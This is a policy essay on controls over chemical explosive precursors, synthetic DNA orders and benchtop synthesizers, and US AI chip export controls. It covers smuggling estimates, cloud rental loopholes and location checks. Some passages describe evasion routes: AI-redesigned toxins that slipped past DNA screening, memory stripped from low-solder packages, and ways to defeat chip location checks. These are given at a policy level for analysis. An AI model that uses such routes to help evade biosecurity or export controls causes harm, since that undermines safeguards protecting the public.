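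### The European Union's limits on explosives precursors

The European Union (EU) restricts which chemicals private individuals can buy. A 2013 regulation barred shops from selling the public certain chemicals above set concentrations, although member states could make exceptions through licences or registers. Its replacement, which has applied since February 2021, abolished the registers and requires sellers, including online marketplaces, to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours.

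Professional users are exempt, because farmers need fertiliser and hairdressers need bleach. Sellers therefore have to judge who is a professional. Anders Breivik, who killed eight people with a bomb in Oslo in 2011, had set up a farm business before he ordered fertiliser.

The European Commission evaluated the first regulation and concluded that the rules had helped reduce the threat but needed strengthening. Member states had applied them differently, and many sellers did not know about them. Terrorists also kept using home-made explosives, including in Paris in 2015 and Brussels in 2016. The Commission had counts of suspicious-purchase reports and the opinions of officials and businesses, but no estimate of attacks prevented comparable to the methamphetamine figures.

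Better data might not have helped much. Suppose a region averages four such bombings a year and a control has no effect. About 24 per cent of years would have two or fewer bombings anyway, according to the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for rare independent events. A halving of attacks in one year would therefore be weak evidence that the control worked. Governments have to judge such controls mainly by whether they would stop a plausible buyer, and the simplest way to test that is to have someone pose as one and try to make a purchase.

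### How suppliers screen DNA orders

Laboratories can order a gene by sending its sequence to a company as text, and they receive the DNA by post. Wittmann and colleagues, in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, call this step a key choke point because it turns a digital design into physical material. The supplier can read the customer's design in the order, which the seller of a solvent or a computer chip cannot do.

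*It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, by Gammack, an executive at a DNA supplier, describes how suppliers screen orders. Software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Much of the work is in this second step, because a vaccine laboratory, for example, may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

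Companies began screening synthetic DNA orders without any law requiring it. They took the first steps after scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). Many of the larger suppliers later joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol.

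Gammack calls the arrangement largely an honour system. Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning away a customer, who can then go to a company that does not screen. Gammack has a commercial interest in making competitors bear the same costs, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists industry capture of the regulator among the risks. His argument is still sound, because an attacker needs only one supplier to fill the order, whereas a state building an arsenal has to keep buying.

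### Test orders

In 2006 a journalist at the Guardian ordered a short, harmlessly altered piece of smallpox DNA, and a supplier posted it to a home address in London. In 2023, with approval from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), MIT researchers placed orders with 38 suppliers for pieces of the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic, and 36 sent them.

Nearly every company failed the test, which measured the one thing that screening is supposed to do. Membership of a consortium or a promise to screen is evidently poor evidence that a company would stop a deceptive order. The suppliers had not broken any law, however, and turning a set of DNA fragments into a virus takes considerable laboratory skill.

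Sentinel Bio, a foundation that funds work on DNA security, has set goals for 2030 that reflect this (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It wants more than 80 per cent of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants ordinary customers to keep getting DNA cheaply and easily.

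They also aim to keep attackers from finding out which companies are lax. If 80 per cent of companies screen, a buyer who picks one at random has a one in five chance of avoiding a check, whereas a buyer who knows which companies do not screen can avoid checks altogether, despite the other companies' screening. But secrecy also keeps customers and legislators from seeing which companies are failing.

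### Proteins that screening software did not recognise

Screening software that looks for known threats may miss altered versions of them. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. They used openly available AI programs to redesign proteins of concern, such as toxins, and found that the software suppliers use failed to flag thousands of the variants.

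They then worked with the industry to fix the software before publishing. Donlon reports that in a second trial the updated tools caught 97 per cent of the most dangerous sequences. Both trials took place entirely on computers. No one made the proteins, so some of those the tools missed might not have worked, and the study does not show that anybody could have caused harm with them.

The repair is encouraging because one group of researchers and companies managed it without new legislation, but it has to be repeated as design programs improve. A scientist commenting for the Science Media Centre expected it to be harder to recognise a dangerous protein that does not derive from any known one. Comparison with a database cannot identify such a protein, and predicting from a sequence alone what a new protein will do in the body remains difficult. *Biosecurity needs upkeep*, in the Hindustan Times,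 points out that somebody must also pay for regular updates and check that suppliers install them.

Monrad and colleagues accept that screening may become less reliable than they had hoped. They say that AI agents may make many current screening protocols inadequate without further repairs, and that new ways of assembling DNA from short pieces require suppliers to screen shorter orders. Their foundation funds screening and, unusually for a funder, states in writing that it would give this work a lower priority if screening stopped working.

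### The law in late 2026

The United States first made screening a condition of research funding. An April 2024 framework required scientists with federal life-science grants to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In May 2025 a presidential order directed agencies to revise or replace the framework. The replacement was issued on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

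*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes new rules that require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening tools and test both tools and suppliers with deceptive orders. Flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI.

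A researcher who violates the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. Reporting an order may matter as much as refusing it, because a buyer who is only refused can try another supplier, while a report could start an investigation after the first attempt.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but even then it will not apply to private laboratories, companies or individuals. Terrorists are unlikely to have federal grants, so the policy can obstruct them only indirectly, if suppliers that need certification choose to screen all their customers. Suppliers are not required to do so. Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist, hopes they will. Drew Endy of Stanford considers the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have enough money for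 the work.

Bills before Congress would close much of this gap. Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version in January 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). A House bill followed on 31 August, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it as still in committee. California has considered a state law.

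Mandatory DNA synthesis screening has unusually broad support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter supporting it in June, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The letter, which Ossoff (2026) quoted to the White House, warns that AI may erode the "knowledge barriers" that have kept biological weapons from bad actors. If that happens, prevention will depend more on controlling physical inputs.

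The EU has proposed screening duties but not yet adopted them. The Commission included them in its Biotech Act, dated 16 December 2025 according to the Spanish industry association AseBio (2026). Suppliers of "biotechnology products of concern" would have to verify who their customers are and why they need the products, according to IQVIA's *The EU's Biotech Act proposal* (2026). In the proposal, published by the Council of the EU, the Commission argues that absent or differing national rules weaken prevention and put careful companies at a disadvantage. A committee of Austria's upper house was still debating the proposal on 7 October 2026, according to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026). The United Kingdom published non-binding guidance in October 2024 asking suppliers to screen.

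Hopkins thinks American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to the United States. This is plausible for companies with many American customers, but the United States has no such leverage over a supplier that sells only in its own country. American law also can't reach the buyers there.

### Machines that print DNA

Bostrom's suggestion that a few monitored companies should sell DNA as a service assumed that laboratories would not own the machines that make it. Some laboratories now own benchtop synthesizers, so no outside supplier sees what they make. These machines move DNA production from a few large sites to many small ones, as the centrifuge did for uranium enrichment.

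Governments can still regulate the sale of these machines. In AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), James Diggans, one of Wittmann's co-authors, notes that a 2023 US executive order encouraged manufacturers to screen buyers of their equipment. That check happens once, and the machine may later change hands or be used for another purpose. The November 2026 policy therefore also requires new machines to block any job that a verified screening tool has not approved, with limited exceptions for offline use. This builds the control into the product, much like the location checks that Hendrycks and colleagues want in AI chips.

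The new rules exempt machines already in laboratories. Wang reports that Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, worries about the many older synthesizers in use, since the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them. These machines will wear out, so this gap should shrink if the rules last. Gronvall also points out that scientists can modify organisms without synthesizing DNA from scratch, and she wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Restrictions on biological data might cover some of the remaining routes. Monrad and colleagues write that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full time on securing benchtop synthesizers.

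## AI chips: the export controls since 2022

Governments use rules on chemicals and synthetic DNA against small groups, which may need only one successful purchase. The American controls on AI chips target China, whose developers want hundreds of thousands of them. These controls can leave the developers short even if many chips get through, so their effect depends on how many do.

### From design to data centre

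Nvidia and a few mostly American rivals design AI processors, using design software that comes mostly from American firms. TSMC makes most of the processors in Taiwan with ASML's lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, and with other tools from American and Japanese companies. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. TSMC or a packaging company joins the memory to the processor. Manufacturers such as Supermicro and Dell then build the finished chips into servers, often with eight in each.

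The United States and its allies control chokepoints at almost every step of making a chip. Lithography is probably the hardest for China to get around. Chinese toolmakers gained market share in several kinds of chipmaking equipment in 2025, but lithography remained one of their weakest areas, according to *export controls*, a summary of work by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

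American export law also covers goods that foreign companies make with certain American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some of this technology, so the United States can stop a foreign company such as TSMC from filling a Chinese order.

The United States has much less control over servers. Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), points out that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user. Most of this happens outside the United States, and each sale is an opportunity for diversion, the transfer of a chip from a lawful buyer to a forbidden one.

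### Defining a forbidden chip

On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad controls, which restricted both advanced chips and the equipment that China would need to make its own. A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded limits on both its computing speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange on its A100 and H100 chips and sold the new versions in China as the A800 and H800.

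BIS closed that gap in October 2023. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that the new rule replaced the limit on data exchange with one on performance density. The calculation has two parts:

total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bits in each operation

performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

An H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which, multiplied by 8 bits, gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The rule restricted data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and slower chips if their performance per unit of chip area was high enough. Without this density test, a company could have sold many small chips that were fast for their size but each fell below the TPP limit. BIS also extended the licence requirements to 43 countries, because Chinese buyers had been ordering through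 third countries.

Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370, just below the 2,400 at which the next tier of restrictions began. But Nvidia gave the H20 faster memory than the H100. A processor running a language model spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so the H20 was better at running these models than its TPP implied. The supercomputer controls of the 1990s had the same weakness, since their speed rating also did not account for memory.

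In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory. Friedman and O'Casey (2024), in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, report that BIS also added 140 organisations to the list of those that need a licence to receive American goods.

The Biden administration's last major rule, in January 2025, covered the whole world. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes three groups of countries: eighteen close allies could buy freely, most others could buy up to a national cap, and sensitive countries would usually get no licence. A buyer could order up to about 1,700 H100s a year (26.9 million TPP) without a licence. The rule also restricted the weights of the most advanced closed models.

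Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, but Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce it. BIS did not formally withdraw the rule until November 2026. The older controls on China stayed in force throughout.

### Offering China an older chip

In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China, which amounted to a ban. By then China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch estimates that they had the combined computing capacity of around 220,000 H100s.

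The United States lifted the ban on Nvidia's H20 chip in July. Beijing then told Chinese companies to stop buying it. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that about 700,000 H20s for Chinese customers sat idle.

President Trump went further in December 2025 and offered China the H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that BIS set the following month. Officials would judge each application separately, and Nvidia's sales of the chip to China could not exceed half its sales to American customers. A third party had to test the chips in the United States, and they would incur a 25 per cent tariff as they passed through the country.

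David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, had hoped that slightly outdated American chips would take customers from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. Within a week of Trump's announcement, he conceded that the Chinese government had "figured that out" (Eastland, 2025, *China rejecting Nvidia's H200 chips, pushing for self-reliance*).

Beijing let in only a few of Nvidia's H200 chips. By November 2026 about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report that relies on unnamed sources. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to late October, then stopped shipping them without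 giving a reason. The United States still banned sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips to China.

### Resellers and front companies

Smugglers usually order through a company outside China that looks like an ordinary customer. The US Department of Justice has charged several people linked to Supermicro with sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to such a company. According to the indictment, most of the servers the company ordered ended up in China, including $510 million worth that arrived in April and May 2025.

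Another large case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company with data centres in Malaysia. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has publicly shown where the other 50,000 went, and they may not all be in China.

Epoch tried to estimate the total volume of smuggling in two ways, by counting the chips diverted from lawful supply chains and by counting those that reached users in China. The two counts should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip belongs in both.

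The first method starts with twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025. They range from a college student with six chips to the Supermicro case, and add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost 90 per cent of that. Epoch reduces the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then increases it to allow for smuggling that nobody has noticed:

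total smuggled = alleged amount × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The estimate depends mostly on the last term, the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists detect. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really arrived, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 per cent, 600,000 at 25 per cent, and 1.5 million at 10 per cent.

Epoch's central guess for the detection rate is 25 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 10 to 80, although a note to the same analysis gives the upper end as 60. Epoch based the guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent). It argues that detection should be easier than interception because catching a regular smuggler also exposes earlier shipments. That is reasonable, but tax evasion has little in common with chip smuggling, and no evidence from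 the chip trade settles the figure.

The second method starts with dealers in China, where selling restricted chips is legal and dealers advertise. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. Epoch multiplies the number of dealers by their likely sales, which it estimates at about 200 to 12,000 chips a year per dealer. It then adds an amount for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

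The first method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second gives 700,000. Combining them, Epoch estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 into China through 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This interval is narrower than the one from either method alone, because independent errors tend to cancel out. But the errors here are only partly independent, so the true uncertainty is probably wider. For example, some of the $1 billion of smuggled chips that the Financial Times reported in mid-2025 may have come from the alleged Supermicro scheme.

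Epoch compares its results with earlier ones from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent interval (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
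| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates differ more in computing power than in the number of chips, because they assume different mixes of chips. For 2024, Epoch assumed that about 83 per cent of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed about 67 per cent, with a larger share of older A100s. For 2025, Epoch counted more of the newest chips than ChinaTalk did. The broad agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence because they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch modelled its second method on CNAS's work.

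### Memory attached to a processor

The December 2024 memory rule covers stacks of high-bandwidth memory sold separately. When the memory comes packaged with a processor, officials judge the combined product mainly by the processor's performance. A weak processor with good memory can therefore be legal to export even when the same memory alone is not.

The H20 was one lawful way to import such memory. In 2025 SemiAnalysis described a cruder one, in which a packaging company attached Samsung memory to a cheap, outdated processor with weak solder that melted at a low temperature. The product could legally be exported to China, where the buyer could heat it, remove the memory and attach it to a Chinese AI processor. SemiAnalysis inferred part of this from the unusual solder, and it is uncertain how many stacks of memory China obtained this way.

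Regulators could close this route by assessing the memory in a package separately from the processor. That would also affect ordinary products that contain such memory, so officials would have to decide whether a processor was a real product or just a way to ship the memory. BIS's November 2026 rule might help indirectly. It was meant to control advanced processors, not memory, but it tightened licensing for chip factories and packaging companies whose customers are not approved designers.

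### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies that could not buy H100s could still rent them in other countries. The October 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not say whether renting counted. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, much of it for TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and other Chinese companies.

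Rented chips leave the United States with more control than smuggled ones, because they stay in places where American officials have some influence and their owner can cut off a customer's access. But the owner cannot take back a model that the customer has already trained.

In November 2026 BIS restricted the practice by requiring exporters to get a licence to supply any data centre, in any country, that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or about twenty other countries. That is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit applies both to single sites and to groups of data centres that operate as one system. A Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips in each of several unconnected places, which would be awkward for training a leading model but adequate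 for much else. The rule therefore restricts the training of frontier models but does little to stop a small group from renting enough chips to reach a fixed level of capability.

Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, so ByteDance could presumably keep renting chips to rank TikTok videos. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates now need a licence whoever their customers are. If a foreign data centre will not identify its customers, the exporter must assume the worst.

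The rule may not survive a legal challenge. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its powers, and had supported a bill to extend them, which Congress never passed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. BIS also maintains that exporting chips to a foreign data centre has been illegal since 2023 if a Chinese company rents more than half of the centre's capacity, which will surprise companies that thought they were complying.

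Rental may have given China more access to chips than smuggling did. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in a year. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that sum would buy roughly 2.5 million to 3.5 million H100-equivalents, several times Epoch's estimate for two years of smuggling. The comparison is very rough, since some of those chips would have served other customers. Nvidia expected no loss of revenue because other buyers were waiting.

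### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to come with a way to check that nobody has diverted them to China. CSET assessed five methods: visits by inspectors, mailing chips back for inspection, video inspections, inventory software, and automatic location checks. Only visits and one kind of automatic location check met all four of its criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

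In that check, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. If the signal travels at speed v and the round trip takes time t, the distance d between chip and server satisfies

d ≤ vt / 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in an optical fibre. The signal has to travel both ways, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. It cannot be in mainland China, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away at its nearest point. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* rates timing as harder to fake than satellite positioning, though satellite positioning is more precise.

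The method is better at clearing honest owners than at finding smuggled chips. A slow reply may mean that the chip is far away or that the network is busy. If a smuggler keeps the chip offline, officials learn that it has stopped answering but not where it is. The chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, and if somebody extracted that key, a different device near the server could answer instead. If the chip is close to the Chinese border, a fast reply cannot show which side it is on.

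Inspectors can see whether a server exists and open it, but they have to travel to it. CSET simulated more than 10 million combinations of costs and conditions, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing checks did. CSET recommends timing checks, with a small number of inspections to follow up. Feldgoise says these checks would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

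Investigators also have to follow up leads, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained. The Senate passed a bill in May 2026 that would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting fines, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. For chips already in use, these payments might help more than location checks, since they need no new technology and people inside a smuggling business know things that a timing signal cannot reveal.

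The chip industry resisted tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives only Foster's account, and Nvidia did not comment.

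On 30 November, however, Nvidia announced that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to install its tracking software. It remains unclear whether such software would withstand tampering by a smuggler who controls the machine. CSET found that inventory software in general was not secure enough.

In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two related bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. The Match Act would put more pressure on ASML and Tokyo Electron to limit their sales to China. None of the three bills was law yet, although Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades.

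A March version of the Chip Security Act gave the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and let it choose among several methods, including "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, sensibly objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that periodic visits need not be surprise visits. An owner who knows the date can move chips beforehand.

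### How much computing power China has

Epoch's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 through lawful imports and its own production, compared with a world total of around 22 million. The next table adds the low, middle and high estimates of smuggling to China's lawful stock.

| Smuggled | China's total | Smuggled share of China's total | China's share of the world total |
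|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.5 million | 19 per cent | 7 per cent |
| 660,000 | 1.9 million | 35 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 57 per cent | 13 per cent |

China has a small share of the world's AI computing power, even on the highest estimate of smuggling. The United States probably holds more than half, and even half would be about six times as much as China has on the middle estimate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of known large systems, found about 75 per cent of their capacity in the United States and 15 per cent in China, though it covered only a minority of the world's chips.

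These totals count chips by location. They leave out those that Chinese companies rent abroad, so they understate the computing power available to Chinese developers, perhaps by a lot.

Smuggling still matters to China because, on the middle estimate, it increased the country's stock of AI computing power by about 55 per cent. It matters less to the balance between China and the United States, because the smuggled total of 660,000 H100-equivalents is roughly what one American developer, xAI, had at the time.

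### What the controls caused

The controls changed what Nvidia sold. The company designed the A800, H800 and H20 only to fit the rules. The controls also created the market in smuggled chips, since buyers wouldn't pay a broker extra for chips they could buy directly from Nvidia.

Prices give some idea of the burden. Several cases in Epoch's list put the manufacturer's price of an H100 at about $25,000, while three deals with Chinese brokers work out at roughly $50,000 per chip. The H20, which could be bought lawfully, cost about $82,000 per H100-equivalent ($18 billion for 220,000), although its fast memory made it worth more for running models than this figure suggests.

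The controls thus made computing power roughly 2 to 3.3 times as expensive. By the earlier formula, in which the training cost of a given capability falls sixfold a year, a developer with a fixed budget must wait five to eight months longer for that capability. At the frontier, the lag would last as long as prices stayed higher. This calculation assumes that buyers can get as many chips as they can pay for. Chinese developers often could not, so the real delay may have been longer.

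It is much harder to show that the controls are the reason China has so little computing power. Nvidia's sales are weak evidence for this. Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025) shows China's share of Nvidia's revenue falling from 26 per cent in 2021 to 13 per cent in 2024, but its sales there rose from $7.1 billion to $17.1 billion. China's share fell because customers elsewhere increased their spending even faster, and some of them would have done so without any controls.

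If China had kept a 26 per cent share without the controls, it would have had about 5.7 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.9 million, which would mean the controls reduced its potential stock by two-thirds. That estimate is probably too high, because Nvidia's 2021 revenue included many graphics cards for computer games, and Chinese companies might not have matched the later American spending on AI.

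Beijing's own decisions also make it harder to judge the effect of the American controls, especially after mid-2025. The Chinese government kept out the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which would have increased China's stock by about a third. By October 2026, according to CNA, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. The American controls cannot explain all of that increase, because the United States had started to allow H200 sales during the year. They explain more of the price of Blackwell servers, which the United States still banned and dealers offered for over 20 million yuan.

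The same report contains better evidence that Chinese companies were short of good chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that the rules allow, with a combined list price of over $35 billion. They evidently had the money and the demand, and would surely have spent much of that money on better chips if both governments had let them.

Chinese models have also stayed some months behind the best American ones. Limited computing power could explain the lag, but so could differences in talent, data or access to other developers' models, and Chinese models were already behind before October 2022.

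### Defenders and critics

Supporters of the controls mostly cite military risk. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told colleagues that the dispute was about "the future of military warfare", not video games. His committee voted 42 to 2 in January 2026 for a bill to license chip exports, over Sacks's opposition, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Supporters also treat the smuggling as evidence that China depends on American chips. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that a House committee concluded that DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips to develop its model.

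Smuggling shows that the chips are valuable to China. Whether denying them makes the United States safer depends on what the Chinese armed forces would do with more computing power. A military system may need far fewer chips than a leading commercial model.

In December 2025, Nvidia claimed that "three years of overbroad export controls fueled America's foreign competitors" and cost American taxpayers billions of dollars. The company has an obvious interest in selling more chips, but the argument does not depend on its motives. If Chinese customers cannot rely on American suppliers, they have a reason to buy worse Chinese products until those products improve.

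The H200 sales tested one version of this argument, that offering China good chips would slow its effort to replace them. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judged that the sales would ease Chinese developers' immediate shortage of chips but did not appear to be changing the push for home-made ones. Beijing's refusal to admit most of the H200s supports that judgment, but it does not refute Nvidia's wider claim. When Washington made the offer, China had spent three years under the controls and had good reason to expect that a later administration would withdraw the offer.

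## Substitution: when denial produces a rival supplier

Nvidia complains that export controls strengthen its competitors. This is a complaint about substitution, in which a buyer denied an input makes its own version or switches to a different technical route. Iraq tried a different route when it revived electromagnetic enrichment of uranium. China is mostly trying to make its own chips. If it succeeds, the United States will lose a large customer and its leverage over that customer.

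### How denial pays for a competitor

Without a control, a domestic producer with an inferior product sells very little. A control raises the price of the foreign product because buyers have to pay smugglers or compete for whatever still gets through. Smuggled and downgraded Nvidia chips cost Chinese buyers roughly 2 to 3.3 times the normal price for the same computing power. A Chinese chip that costs twice Nvidia's normal price for the same computing power could then be a reasonable purchase, though few people would have bought it before the control.

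Some customers will buy the home product even while imports are available, because they fear the next ban. The producer can show these orders to banks and investors, and a government that sees dependence as a danger will add subsidies. Production then brings experience. Economists often assume that each doubling of a producer's total output to date cuts its unit cost by a fixed share r, so that after d doublings

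cost = starting cost × (1 − r)^d

If r is 20 per cent, a producer that starts at twice the foreign price must double its total output just over three times, to nearly nine times the original amount, to match that price. But computing power per dollar doubles about every two years, so if the producer took two years to do this, the foreign price of computing power would have halved and the producer would still be about twice as expensive.

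A chokepoint weakens once the country denied supply can manage without imports. If that country then exports the technology, as A. Q. Khan did with centrifuges, the chokepoint also stops working against its buyers.

How long a rival supplier takes to develop an input depends partly on how complex the input is and on whether the supplier can buy the machines and materials it needs. If it can't, it has to find substitutes for those first. A large market helps because it spreads the development cost over more units. If designing a chip and building its factory costs $10 billion, that adds $1,000 to the cost of each chip if the supplier makes ten million, but $100,000 if it makes only a hundred thousand.

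### The satellite rules of 1999

In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite, Intelsat 708, failed at launch. American companies allegedly helped the Chinese find the cause, and Congress feared that the advice had also improved Chinese missiles. Congress therefore moved commercial satellites from ordinary export rules back to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which are meant for weapons, with effect from 1999. From 2002 the French company Alcatel Space marketed satellites as "ITAR-free". The Space Review reported that no Chinese operator had bought a satellite subject to the American rules since the change.

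American manufacturers' share of the world market fell steeply by several measures. The table draws on Satellite Today (2000), Center for Strategic and International Studies figures in Satellite Today's *Experts See Export Controls Harming U.S. Sales* (2006), and Hoffner's *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (2020).

| Measure | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts for commercial geostationary satellites | 75 per cent (1995–99) | 38 per cent (January to July 2000) |
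| Commercial satellite manufacturing, average share | 83 per cent (before 1999) | 50 per cent (by 2006) |
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63 per cent (1996–98) | 41 per cent (2002–05), then 69 per cent (2013) |

In 2011 William Reinsch, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, called the U.S. satellite industry's lost market share "permanently lost" in Satellite Today's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry*. Two years later the share was higher than before 1999, although the ITAR rules stayed in force until November 2014. Hoffner takes this recovery as evidence that people had blamed ITAR for too much. The telecommunications crash of 2001 had bankrupted American satellite companies, and Europe and China had their own reasons to build space industries.

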